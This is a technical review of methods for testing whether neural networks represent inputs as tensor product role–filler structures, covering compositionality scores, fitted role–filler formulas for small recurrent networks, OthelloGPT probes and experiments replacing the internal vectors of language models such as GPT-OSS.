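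In this definition the sentences are part of the shortest program, so the experimenter doesn't choose the parts. Elmoznino and colleagues regard this as an advantage over TRE, but it is also a drawback when testing for role–filler structure, because C doesn't depend on which attribute each part of the vector stands for. For example, the codes (a, b) and (a XOR b, b) consist of the same four vectors, so C is the same for both if the objects are equally common. A second version of the measure fixes the sentences in advance. With the attributes as sentences, the XOR code needs only a few more bits than (a, b), for one extra operation, so by this measure it is almost as compositional. An additive fit, however, leaves half of the XOR code's variance unexplained. The two measures can reasonably disagree because a rule can be short without being linear, and the TPR hypothesis requires a linear rule.

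Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimated it, and only for the version with fixed sentences. They trained a network on a growing set of examples and added up the bits it needed to predict each new one. They tested emergent languages with and without iterated learning. In iterated learning, the experimenter periodically resets the networks and trains them on the previous generation's messages. Ordinary training gave a score of 1, which means the messages were arbitrary labels, and iterated learning gave a higher score. Topographic similarity ranked the two in the same order, but its absolute values can't be interpreted in this way.

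Image captions in five natural languages had about equal description-length scores, but their topographic similarity was near 0 for four languages and −0.2 for Japanese. The comparison assumes that all five languages are equally expressive, and a translation model produced four of the five sets of captions from English. Elmoznino and colleagues left the version without fixed sentences for future work, and they concede that measures restricted to linear functions may be more stable.

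### Scores for language models since 2025

Some researchers now apply these scores to codes that language models invent. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents play 200 rounds of a game in which one must identify an object from the other's message. The paper uses topographic similarity over the last 50 rounds as its main indicator of compositional structure. The game has only eight objects, so an agent could memorise a separate message for each.

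Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used larger sets and two models from different providers. Only the models' prompts changed, not their weights. In one game, the message had room for a separate block of symbols for each letter of the object's name, and the models arrived at a code that used such blocks. In the other, the 216 objects had three-letter names drawn from a six-letter alphabet, and messages had eight binary symbols, one fewer than separate blocks would need. In some runs the models succeeded with a place-value code, which treats the whole message as one number.

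A simple code of this kind gives each letter a value from 0 to 5 and writes 36x + 6y + z in binary. Changing z from 1 to 2 alters two symbols if x and y are both 0 (00000001 becomes 00000010), but four if x is 0 and y is 1 (00000111 becomes 00001000). The code therefore can't have perfect topographic similarity under Hamming distance. The message is still exactly additive when read as a number, so a low score on the symbols would not rule out a simple rule.

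Studies of models' internal vectors mostly test whether vectors combine by addition. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, reconstructed vectors for combinations of attributes left out of the fit. The reconstructions improved during training and towards the deeper layers of a transformer, then got worse at the top layer. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared vectors for whole words with the sums of the vectors for their pieces. The results varied by model, so addition is not a general property of transformers. The match lasted into the later layers of some models, disappeared almost at once in others, and was moderate until the last layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5.

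*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) provides useful baselines for phrases. In embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as the near-synonym "red-colored ball" was, and closer than either word alone. A high cosine means little without such comparisons, because if all of a model's vectors share a large common component, the sum of any two has a high cosine with any third. The same caution applies to *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), which scores geographical concepts by the cosine between a composite's vector and its additive approximation.

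High compositionality scores don't guarantee good task performance. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) found that language models reliably form compositional representations of adjective–noun phrases but don't consistently succeed at tasks that depend on them. Addition is also a lenient test for these phrases, because the words in "red ball" already show which is the property and which is the object. Addition would give "house boat" and "boat house" the same vector, even though the words swap roles.

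## Fitting a role–filler formula to small networks

A role–filler fit resembles the fit behind tree reconstruction error, with the tensor product as the composition function. Its main score, however, is whether the target network still gives the right answers. McCoy and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 as the tensor product decomposition network. Their first target networks copied lists of one to six digits. In each network, an encoder turned the list into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder reproduced the list from that vector alone.

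### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a trained target network and one role scheme. For the copying networks, the steps are:

1. Run 40,000 lists through the encoder and store the vector for each.
2. Describe every list as filler–role pairs under the chosen scheme.
3. Give each digit and each role a vector of 20 adjustable numbers. For each list, add up the outer products of the digit vectors with their role vectors, write the 20 × 20 = 400 entries of the sum as one long row, and apply W and b to turn them into 60 numbers.
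4. Adjust the digit vectors, the role vectors, W and b to reduce the mean squared difference between these 60 numbers and the stored vector. The target network stays fixed.
5. Take 5,000 new lists, compute their vectors with the fitted formula, and give these to the original decoder in place of the encoder's vectors.

Substitution accuracy is the share of the new lists that the decoder then writes out without an error. The decoder gets no further training, so it can't learn to compensate for flaws in the fitted vectors, and the fit can't adapt to the decoder's answers because it doesn't receive them during training.

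Substitution accuracy is a better final score than the squared error from step 4 because it counts only errors that affect the output. If the decoder ignores one of the 60 numbers and depends heavily on another, a large error in the first does no harm, while a small error in the second may change a digit. The decoder picks the most probable digit at each step, so it can still pick the right one from a slightly wrong vector. A perfect score therefore means that the fitted vectors are close enough to the real ones for the decoder to produce the right digits, though the two may still differ.

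### How the fit differs from a probe

A probe predicts a property of the input from the vector, while the fit predicts the entire vector from a description of the input. A probe can succeed by using a few directions in the vector and ignoring the rest. For example, a probe that always identifies the first digit does not show how the vector encodes the other five, or whether the first digit's contribution changes with its neighbours. The fit has to account for everything the decoder uses, using a sum in which a digit in a given role always contributes the same term.

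The substitution test also requires the target network's own decoder to produce the output, whereas a probe makes its own predictions. But the test replaces the whole vector at once, so only constituent surgery can show whether each term has the right effect by itself.

### Copying, reversing and interleaving digits

McCoy and colleagues trained copying networks with three designs. The first read and wrote digits from left to right. The second read and wrote in both directions. The third received a tree along with the list and combined the digits along its branches. The table gives average percentages over five networks of each design:

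| | One direction | Both directions | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 99.9 | 83.4 | 98.9 |
| Fit with left-to-right roles | 87.1 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Fit with right-to-left roles | 11.2 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Fit with bidirectional roles | 99.2 | 17.9 | 7.6 |
| Fit with tree positions | 24.6 | 12.8 | 95.8 |
| Fit with Wickelroles | 27.9 | 16.6 | 9.5 |
| Fit with a bag of words | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

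For the one-directional networks, a formula without any recurrence or nonlinearity can take over the encoder's job almost perfectly.

The difference between 87.1% and 11.2% arises only because the lists vary in length. If all lists had six digits, left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles would be the same scheme under different names, since the second digit of six is always the fifth from the end. With left-to-right roles, a 2 in second place must contribute the same term to a list of three digits as to a list of six. With bidirectional roles, each length has its own set of roles, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. The scores therefore suggest that "second place" has nearly, but not exactly, the same vector at every length. McCoy and colleagues call such roles mildly bidirectional. One plausible cause is that the encoder updates its vector after every digit, so the second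 digit goes through more updates in a long list.

The best-fitting roles were different for other tasks. In one-directional networks that reverse lists, right-to-left roles reached 98.6% and left-to-right roles only 6.2%. This makes sense because the decoder must begin with the last digit, however long the list is. For interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the two ends, bidirectional roles reached 99.2%, while neither left-to-right nor right-to-left roles exceeded 27%.

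McCoy and colleagues also combined each type of encoder with each type of decoder, and found that the decoder had more influence on the roles. When a left-to-right encoder was paired with a tree decoder, tree positions fitted its vectors at 88.1%, and no other scheme exceeded 10.5%. The results also suggest that the poor fit of the fully bidirectional networks came from the decoder, since bidirectional roles fitted the bidirectional encoder at 92.1% when its decoder was one-directional, while even the left-to-right encoder reached only 40.0% with a bidirectional decoder.

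### Which parts of the formula matter

McCoy and colleagues varied the fit on the reversing network to see what it depends on. They first removed W, choosing filler and role vectors whose outer product already had 60 entries. No combination of vector sizes then scored above 0.1%, while the same sizes scored up to 99% with W. The network's vectors thus have the TPR pattern only in a stretched and rotated form, as in the four-number example in the first section.

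Accuracy depended on the size of the role vectors, as Smolensky's theorem on unbinding predicts. Lists of up to six digits have six right-to-left roles, and six vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least six components. Accuracy was 99% with six components per role, 67% with five, 37% with four and 14% with three, even though the filler vectors grew as the role vectors shrank.

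Changing the binding operation gave a less clear result. The elementwise product multiplies each number in the filler vector by the number in the same position in the role vector. With 60 numbers per vector, it did as well as the tensor product for right-to-left roles, reaching 99.2%. The fit therefore can't identify one binding operation as the network's own. This doesn't count against the TPR, because the elementwise product is the diagonal of the outer product, and a suitable W could ignore the other entries.

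Circular convolution is a binding operation that compresses the outer product to the size of one filler vector. It reached 96.4% substitution accuracy with right-to-left roles but only 6.6% with bidirectional ones. Bidirectional roles can represent anything right-to-left roles can, so a solution at least as good must have existed, but training failed to find it. Low substitution accuracy can therefore also result from a badly trained fit.

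### Sentence encoders that ignored most of the structure

The sentence encoders of the time gave much weaker results. McCoy and colleagues tested four:

- InferSent, trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another
- SPINN, trained on the same task but with a tree for each sentence
- a tree-based model trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews
- Skip-thought, trained to predict the sentences before and after a given one

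These models don't write out the sentence they receive, so the substitution test needed a different judge. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the encoders' own vectors, froze them, and counted how often they gave the same answer for the fitted vectors. On rating sentiment, detecting paraphrases and judging similarity, structured roles had no marked advantage over a bag of words. The largest differences appeared on deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, where chance agreement is 33%:

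| Encoder | Bag of words | Best structured scheme |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 71% | 77% |
| SPINN | 58% | 76% |
| Sentiment model | 49% | 67% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% |

The tree-position scheme fitted SPINN and the sentiment model best, as expected from their design. No scheme fitted Skip-thought. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders hold a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure.

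A separate check supports this. It measured the distance between the two sides of equations between sentence vectors, like the one with "I see now". In all four encoders, the gap was largest for the equations that a bag of words should satisfy. For Skip-thought, this gap was 51% of the average distance between vectors, compared with 24% for the equations that test bidirectional roles. The encoders were therefore sensitive to word order in carefully matched sentences, although a bag of words could reproduce much of their behaviour on ordinary ones. A likely reason is that their training tasks rarely required word order. Earlier work had reached high accuracy on the entailment task with a model that did not use it.

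### Letting the fit find its own roles

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROLE, the version of the fit that learns its own roles. ROLE has a table of 50 role vectors with no predefined meaning. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word 50 weights that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the vectors in the table. The outer product, the sum, W and b work as before.

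In a true role–filler structure, each word has one role. ROLE's training therefore includes penalties that push each word's weights towards a single 1 and 49 zeros and discourage two words from sharing a role.

Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. "Jump opposite left", for example, means turning left twice and then jumping. Commands can combine with "and" or with "after", which reverses their order. The target network compressed each command into 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. None of the usual role schemes fitted it well:

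| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, as weighted averages | 94.83% |
| Learned, then one role per word and a new fit | 92.44% |
| Learned, with each word switched to its highest-weighted role | 81.71% |
| Wickelroles | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag of words | 4.52% |
| Tree position | 4.31% |

The 94.83% score is the least convincing of the high scores. The recurrent network inside ROLE reads the whole command, so a weighted average could carry information about the other words that is unrelated to any role. The 92.44% score largely removes this concern because it comes from a new fit that took only a role number for each word from ROLE and learned the vectors from scratch.

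ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues studied its choices and wrote 47 rules that reproduce every role in 98.7% of the 20,910 commands. In "jump around left after walk thrice", ROLE assigns role 11 to "jump", 36 to "around", 8 to "left", 17 to "after", 4 to "walk" and 46 to "thrice". Most of these roles stand for a position within one of the two commands joined by "after", such as "last word before *after*". Role 30 is used only for "and", and role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", so the decoder could use them to determine the order of the actions.

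But a word's role also depends on other words. In the second half of an "after" command, "jump" has role 10 in "jump opposite right thrice" and role 17 in "jump opposite right twice". Replacing one word can therefore change the term for another, so the structure is less clean than in the examples with cats and dogs. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this complicated scheme may help explain why networks of this type fail badly on SCAN commands unlike those in their training.

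Even with learned roles, the formula fit the sentence encoders little or no better than a bag of words did. ROLE's squared error for InferSent was 4.05 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.34 × 10⁻⁴ for the bag of words, and for Skip-thought the bag of words had the lower error. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence that these encoders represent compositional structure, although they don't regard the result as definitive.

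### Perceptrons and Transformers

All of these targets were recurrent or tree-based. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the test to other designs, using networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. They tested multi-layer perceptrons, which pass the whole list through a fixed series of layers, as well as recurrent networks, standard Transformers and Transformers with a single-vector bottleneck.

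Ten networks were trained for each of twelve combinations of design and task, and each network was fitted with five role schemes, for 600 fits in total. All the target networks were nearly perfect at their tasks. Fits with bidirectional roles averaged above 99% in every combination except bottleneck Transformers that reverse lists, where they averaged 97.3%. For recurrent networks that reverse lists, the worst of the ten fits reached 99.98%.

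The standard Transformers provide the weakest evidence. McCoy and colleagues fitted the vector for each letter with a single filler–role pair, so there was no sum to test. Success shows that each vector depends on its letter and that letter's position, and that the other letters make no difference that matters to the decoder. The bottleneck Transformer has to encode up to six letters in one vector, and the additive formula still describes that vector.

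A control task shows that the fits depend on what the network has learned. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same designs to sort letters alphabetically, a bag of words fitted them well, though it had failed on the other three tasks, where order matters. The digit experiments of 2018 had given a similar result for one-directional networks, with 89.2% for a bag of words and 92.3% for bidirectional roles. Networks with tree decoders were an exception. On sorting, tree positions fitted them at 82% to 98%, while a bag of words reached at most 28%. A network can thus keep structural information that its task doesn't require, perhaps because of its decoder's structure.

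### Would any flexible model fit?

McCoy and colleagues argue that their formula can't match just any set of vectors, even with thousands of trainable parameters. Their main evidence is that the 729 Wickelroles did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles on every task and design, despite giving the fit many more parameters. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles, which use equal numbers of parameters, also differed greatly in how well they fit the same network.

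Wickelroles fail even though one can usually reconstruct a list from them by matching each letter's neighbours. In Q M Z C V R, the letter Z has the role M_C. Z's position depends on how many letters come before M, which neither the filler nor the role specifies. Finding that position requires combining several filler–role pairs, but in a TPR each pair adds its term independently of the others.

The formula constrains the fit tightly because it has few terms to work with. With bidirectional roles, a list's vector is b plus one term for each letter, and there are only 26 × 21 = 546 possible terms. These have to add up to a usable vector for any of the roughly 321 million lists of one to six letters, and the test uses lists that the fit has never seen. This can fail, as the same kind of formula with the same 21 roles reached only 17.9% on the 2018 networks that worked in both directions.

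These arguments rule out the possibility that the fit succeeds only because it is large. The target network could still have 546 atomic codes, and only a test on unseen pairs can rule that out.

### The Othello board

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) applied the tensor product to OthelloGPT, a network whose vectors researchers could already read. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer Transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. It receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Li and colleagues (2022) found that its vectors nevertheless encode the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board state if squares are labelled "empty", "current player's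 piece" or "opponent's piece" instead of by colour.

These linear probes treat each of the 64 squares separately, with one direction for each of the three labels, or 192 directions in total. The predicted label for a square is the one with the highest score. Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions share components, with squares as roles and labels as fillers.

Their TPR probe first applies a learned linear map M to the network's vector h, which gives a matrix T = M(h). It then scores label c on square s as

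rₛᵀ T f_c,

where rₛ is the square's vector and f_c is the label's vector. If T were a TPR of the board, multiplying by a suitable rₛ would unbind the square's filler, and the product with f_c would measure how well it matches the label. Despite its name, this is a probe and not a role–filler fit, since it predicts labels from the network's vector and doesn't have to reproduce that vector.

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the TPR probe classified 99% of squares correctly at layer 7, as the linear probes did. It has

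64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

parameters, where 512 is the length of the network's vector. The linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304.

Most of the saving could be achieved by dropping a redundant direction from the linear probe for each square. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough, as Lee and colleagues note. These smaller probes would need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and sharing components among the squares saves only a further 8,954.

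The TPR probe also recovers the earlier linear probes. For a fixed square and label, its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so its parameters determine one direction in the network's vector space. Lee and colleagues calculated these directions and compared them with the independently trained linear probes. The match was almost perfect with 64 numbers per square, but this proves little, because each square can then have its own dimension and the TPR probe is just the linear probes written differently. With 56 numbers per square, the squares have to share dimensions, and the directions were still very similar.

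To check whether any compression would do as well, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes with singular value decomposition, which approximates a matrix with one that has fewer independent directions. At the TPR probe's size, accuracy fell to 85%, and reaching 99% required about 1.5 times as many parameters. They conclude that the TPR probe captures more than general redundancy. The comparison favours the TPR probe, though, because they trained it in its compressed form and compressed the linear probes only after training.

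Next they edited the board. To change the label on a square from c to c′, they calculated the change in T,

rₛ(f_c′ − f_c)ᵀ,

converted it into a change in h with the pseudo-inverse of M (the nearest thing to running M backwards), and added a scaled version to the vector for the latest move at every layer. They then compared the moves that OthelloGPT predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong moves was close to zero, even after edits to several squares at once.

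The network therefore uses these directions to choose its moves. But edits with the ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the factorised version. Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test position, which may make both methods look more reliable than they would be at a fixed strength.

In one control, they gave each of the 192 combinations of square and label its own random vector and represented a board by the sum of its 64 vectors. A TPR probe trained on these sums also reached 99%, even though the code is atomic, so 99% accuracy alone isn't evidence of systematic binding.

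The learned square vectors did differ from those in the control. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes. OthelloGPT's vectors thus reflect the layout of a board that it never received. This is evidence of structure among the roles, but it doesn't show whether each label combines with every square in the same way. Lee and colleagues therefore don't claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a TPR.

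## Fitting a role–filler formula to large language models

The language models in these studies have no separate encoder and decoder, so the test used on the digit and letter networks has to change. For the six tokens of "The spy helped the poet.", a model with 25 layers computes 6 × 25 = 150 vectors, and it can use all of them when processing later tokens. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula first to the full stop's vector alone and then to all the input vectors at once.

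### The vector of the full stop

The first study covered seven open models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2-XL to GPT-OSS-20b. All seven run on a single graphics processor, so the results may not extend to the largest current systems. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the full stop's vectors in five layers of each model. They then passed the fitted vectors to the decoders, which they had trained on the real vectors to write out the preceding text.

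Before training, they rescaled each dimension of the vectors to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Language models' vectors often have a few dimensions that vary far more than the rest but have little effect on the output, and without rescaling these would account for most of the squared error. The rescaling doesn't let the formula fit anything it couldn't fit before, because adjusting W and b could have the same effect.

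| Input | Example | Role schemes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | Bidirectional, predecessor, bag of words | Bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors |
| Simple sentences | The photographer called the teacher. | Subject, verb, object | Perfect |
| Varied sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | Bidirectional, syntactic path, bag of words | Bidirectional roles did best, and better than the real vectors |

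A word's predecessor role is the word before it, so "trouble" has the role "after lion". No noun occurs twice in a list, so these pairs always determine the order. The predecessor scheme did much worse than the bidirectional one, even though it has 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme has 12. This is probably because, as with Wickelroles, the role doesn't specify the word's position.

The perfect score on simple sentences doesn't distinguish grammatical roles from positions. It doesn't rule out atomic codes either, because the fit had 100 numbers for each filler and each role but only 96 different words and three roles to represent. The score does show that each word adds its own contribution to the vector regardless of the other words, at least in the information the decoder uses.

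### Word order against syntax

The varied sentences come from a small grammar with passives, relative clauses and linked clauses, so a word's position can change while its syntactic role stays the same. For example, "avoided" is the main verb in both "The runner avoided the magician" and "The polite runner avoided the magician", but it is the third word in the first sentence and the fourth in the second. With syntactic roles, "avoided" must contribute the same term to both sentences' vectors, while bidirectional roles allow two different terms. The bidirectional fits were substantially more accurate.

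McCoy and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier work such as the structural probe had recovered a good deal of syntax from language models. They thought the decoder might explain the result, because it had learned to write words in their original order and might not have needed syntax. They trained new decoders to write out the sentence's tree, either as nested phrases or as labelled dependencies, and gave them the same fitted vectors, but bidirectional roles still did best. They conclude that the full stop's vector mainly records word order, and that a decoder can learn to work out the tree from that.

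The contrast may be less sharp than it appears from the scores, because a bidirectional role reveals the length of the sentence. Every five-word sentence in this grammar has the pattern of "The runner avoided the magician", so the role (1, 3) always marks a subject. Longer sentences can have different patterns even when they are the same length, so their roles are less informative about syntax.

The result doesn't conflict with the structural probe's findings, because a model could encode syntax in the vectors for individual words and mostly word order in the vector for the full stop.

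### Why the fitted vectors did better than the real ones

For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reproduced 71% of the varied sentences word for word from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted vectors, although it was trained only on real vectors.

For example, suppose that one number in the vector averages 1 when the second word is "doctor" and −1 when it is "lawyer", but varies from sentence to sentence. A decoder can learn to answer "doctor" whenever the number is above 0, but it will be wrong for any sentence whose number falls on the wrong side of 0. A fit that minimises squared error replaces each sentence's number with the average for its word, and the decoder always gives the right answer from these averages.

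McCoy and colleagues think the gap arises because the full stop's vectors have a bidirectional TPR structure, the decoder learned to rely on it, and the fit supplies a cleaner version of it. They also see the result as support for limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly.

The gap also shows a weakness of substitution accuracy. The experimenter supplies every word and its position to the fit, so the fitted vector will contain an adjective even if GPT-OSS's vector has lost it. The 96% therefore shows that the decoder can read vectors with this structure. The 71% is a better measure of how much of the sentence can be recovered from GPT-OSS's own vectors.

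### Replacing all the input vectors in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses the structure itself, McCoy and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20b produce the answers in their second study. They gave it six tasks, for which the table shows simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Answer | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 | above 96% |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. | 76% |
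| Code execution | "change" puts Q at the front of a list, y is [S, M, V], run change(y) | [Q, S, M, V] | above 96% |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94% |
| Present tense | The detective who advised the astronauts left. | The detective who advises the astronauts leaves. | above 96% |
| Question | The professor who the painter will help would leave. | Would the professor who the painter will help leave? | above 96% |

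Each task depends on structure. In the present-tense example, "leaves" has to agree with "detective", although "astronauts" is closer.

For every task, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each of the 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors of all the input tokens in all the layers with the fitted vectors, except for fixed text such as the instructions, and GPT-OSS generated its answer from them. The experiments took just over 3,000 hours of GPU time, which is why they cover only one model.

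The role schemes differ in two respects: whether a token's vector contains only that token or the earlier ones too, and whether the roles are positions in the text or positions specific to the task. For "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the hypotheses are:

| Role scheme | What the vector for "helped" contains |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all with the same role |
| Bidirectional, own token | helped as (2, 0) |
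| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | The as (0, 2), spy as (1, 1), helped as (2, 0) |
| Task-specific, own token | helped as verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | The as subject's article in the verb's vector, spy as subject noun in the verb's vector, helped as verb in its own vector |

The last scheme uses pair-based roles, which name both a word's own position and that of the token whose vector contains it. With them, the formula for "helped" is

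W(the ⊗ r₁ + spy ⊗ r₂ + helped ⊗ r₃) + b,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three roles in the last row of the table. In the vector for "poet", "spy" has a different role, "subject noun in the object noun's vector". The design reflects how attention works in a transformer, since how strongly one token's vector draws on another's depends on both tokens. For this five-word sentence, pair-based roles require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 role vectors instead of five.

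The formula remains restrictive. The term for "spy" in the verb's vector depends on "spy" and the two positions, but not on the verb itself. If "stopped" replaces "helped", only the verb's own term may change. Nothing in GPT-OSS guarantees this, because attention can depend on the particular words.

Pair-based, task-specific roles gave the best fit on all six tasks. With the fitted vectors, accuracy dropped most in arithmetic, where it averaged 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS stores several filler–role pairs in each token's vector and that the roles reflect the task. The second conclusion is a matter of degree, since bidirectional roles for all tokens seen so far also fit reasonably well. The best-fitting scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, but they report evidence that this doesn't explain its better fit.

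The scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so a fit could match its accuracy on them while getting different problems wrong.

An additive formula cannot represent the product in an expression such as 7 + −6 * 3, because the digits 6 and 3 each contribute a separate term, and no sum of separate terms can equal a product for all inputs. If it could, 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 would equal 1 × 2 + 2 × 1, but the totals are 5 and 4. Replacing GPT-OSS's vectors with the fitted ones therefore removes any product the model has already stored in them as a quantity. Accuracy hardly falls, so GPT-OSS can evidently complete the multiplication afterwards.

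### The parser behind the roles

McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task to assign the task-specific roles. To give a letter the role "second letter in the list stored as x", the parser has to connect a variable with its value, which is a large part of what the coding task requires. The formula may therefore fit because the parser has already done the computation attributed to the model.

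Training limits this, because the fit has to match GPT-OSS's own vectors. If those vectors never differed between letters stored as x and letters stored as y, the fit would learn the same vector for both roles, and the parser's distinction would have no effect. But the parser makes no mistakes, so if GPT-OSS's vectors carry only a faint or unreliable trace of the variable, the fit can make that trace dependable, much as the full-stop fits improved on the real vectors.

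The experiment also can't show how GPT-OSS arrives at these vectors. The formula supplies the input's vectors at every layer, so the test bypasses the steps that turn one layer's vectors into the next layer's. McCoy and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with how the structure develops during training. They also use only templates whose structure they understand in advance. Extending the method to ordinary text would probably require learning the roles as part of the fit, as Soulos and colleagues did for SCAN.

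### How much of the vector the formula leaves unexplained

A correct answer shows only that the errors in the fitted vectors are harmless. Zhang and McCoy also measured how large they are, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." With 77 nouns and five verbs, there are 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 of them. Their measure is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the fit)/(total squared variation of the vectors around their mean),

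which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit that always predicts the mean. They applied it to three language models, using the full stop's vector in the last layer, and to three embedding models, which developers train to represent a whole text with one vector.

| Model | Type | R² on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
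| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they weren't trained to represent a sentence in the full stop's vector. Even so, the formula fails to account for a quarter to a third of the variation, which is a lot when only three words change.

The missing part is unlikely to be random noise, because a model computes essentially the same vector each time it reads the same sentence. The fits also had at least 128 numbers per filler and four per role, for 82 words and three roles, so W could give each of the 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 word–role pairs any vector. The formula could therefore capture every effect a word has on its own in a given role. Apart from imperfect training, the remainder must come from combinations of words, such as an effect of "nurse" as subject that depends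 on whether the verb is "teach" or "call". The model also uses its last-layer vector to help predict the next word, which may well depend on such combinations.

Variation that the formula leaves unexplained need not affect the output. One of Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks reversed lists of six numbers. The formula fit this network with an R² of only 0.83, but the network's decoder still reversed every test list correctly when given the fitted vectors.

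The two 2026 studies share an author and test some of the same models, so this work is not an independent replication. Lee and colleagues, from a different group, published their Othello study three months earlier, but they used a probe rather than a role–filler fit.

### A linear probe built from the fit

Zhang and McCoy mainly wanted to show that a single fit of the formula can account for several standard tools of interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. They derived each tool from the formula and compared the result with the usual version.

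For a linear probe, the fit supplies W, b, the filler vectors and the role vectors. The probe has to invert the formula, in three steps:

1. Subtract b from the network's vector h and undo W. Call the recovered matrix M.
2. Multiply M by the unbinding vector u of the chosen role, which gives an estimate of the filler's vector.
3. Take the dot product of this estimate with each filler's vector f. The filler with the highest score is the answer.

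A filler's score is therefore f · (Mu). Lee and colleagues used a probe of the same form for the Othello board, but learned the map from h to the matrix directly.

In the four-number example from the first section, "cats chase dogs" had the vector (1, 2, 1, 3), and b was (−1, 2, 1, 3). Subtracting b leaves (2, 0, 0, 0), and undoing W returns the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the agent's unbinding vector, (1, −1), gives (1, 0). The dot product of that result with the vector for cat, (1, 0), is 1, and its dot product with the vector for dog, (0, 1), is 0, so the agent is the cat.

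All three steps are linear apart from adding constants, so they combine into a single probe. For the agent, its scores are the two formulas given with that example:

- cat: (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2
- dog: (x₃ + x₄ − 4)/2

For the patient, the unbinding vector (0, 1) gives

- cat: (x₃ − x₄ + 2)/2
- dog: (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/2

The vector for "dogs chase cats" is (−1, 2, 3, 3). Without any training, the agent probe gives scores of 0 for cat and 1 for dog, and the patient probe gives 1 for cat and 0 for dog.

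Undoing W is harder in a real network. In Zhang and McCoy's small networks, W compresses 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers into 256 or 512, so it has no exact inverse. They use an approximate inverse,

(WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Some directions pass through W only faintly, and an ordinary inverse would magnify any error along them. The λ term limits this. Zhang and McCoy choose λ by comparing recovered matrices with the correct ones for 128 labelled inputs, so the probe does depend on some data beyond the fit. They say that the choice is crucial and that they can't explain in a principled way why the inversion works as well as it does.

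The table compares some of these probes with trained ones. GRUs and LSTMs are types of recurrent network.

| Vector and property | Trained probe | Probe built from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT, object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| LSTM that copies, fifth number | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GRU that reverses, first number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
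| GRU that reverses, last number | 100.0% | 100.0% |

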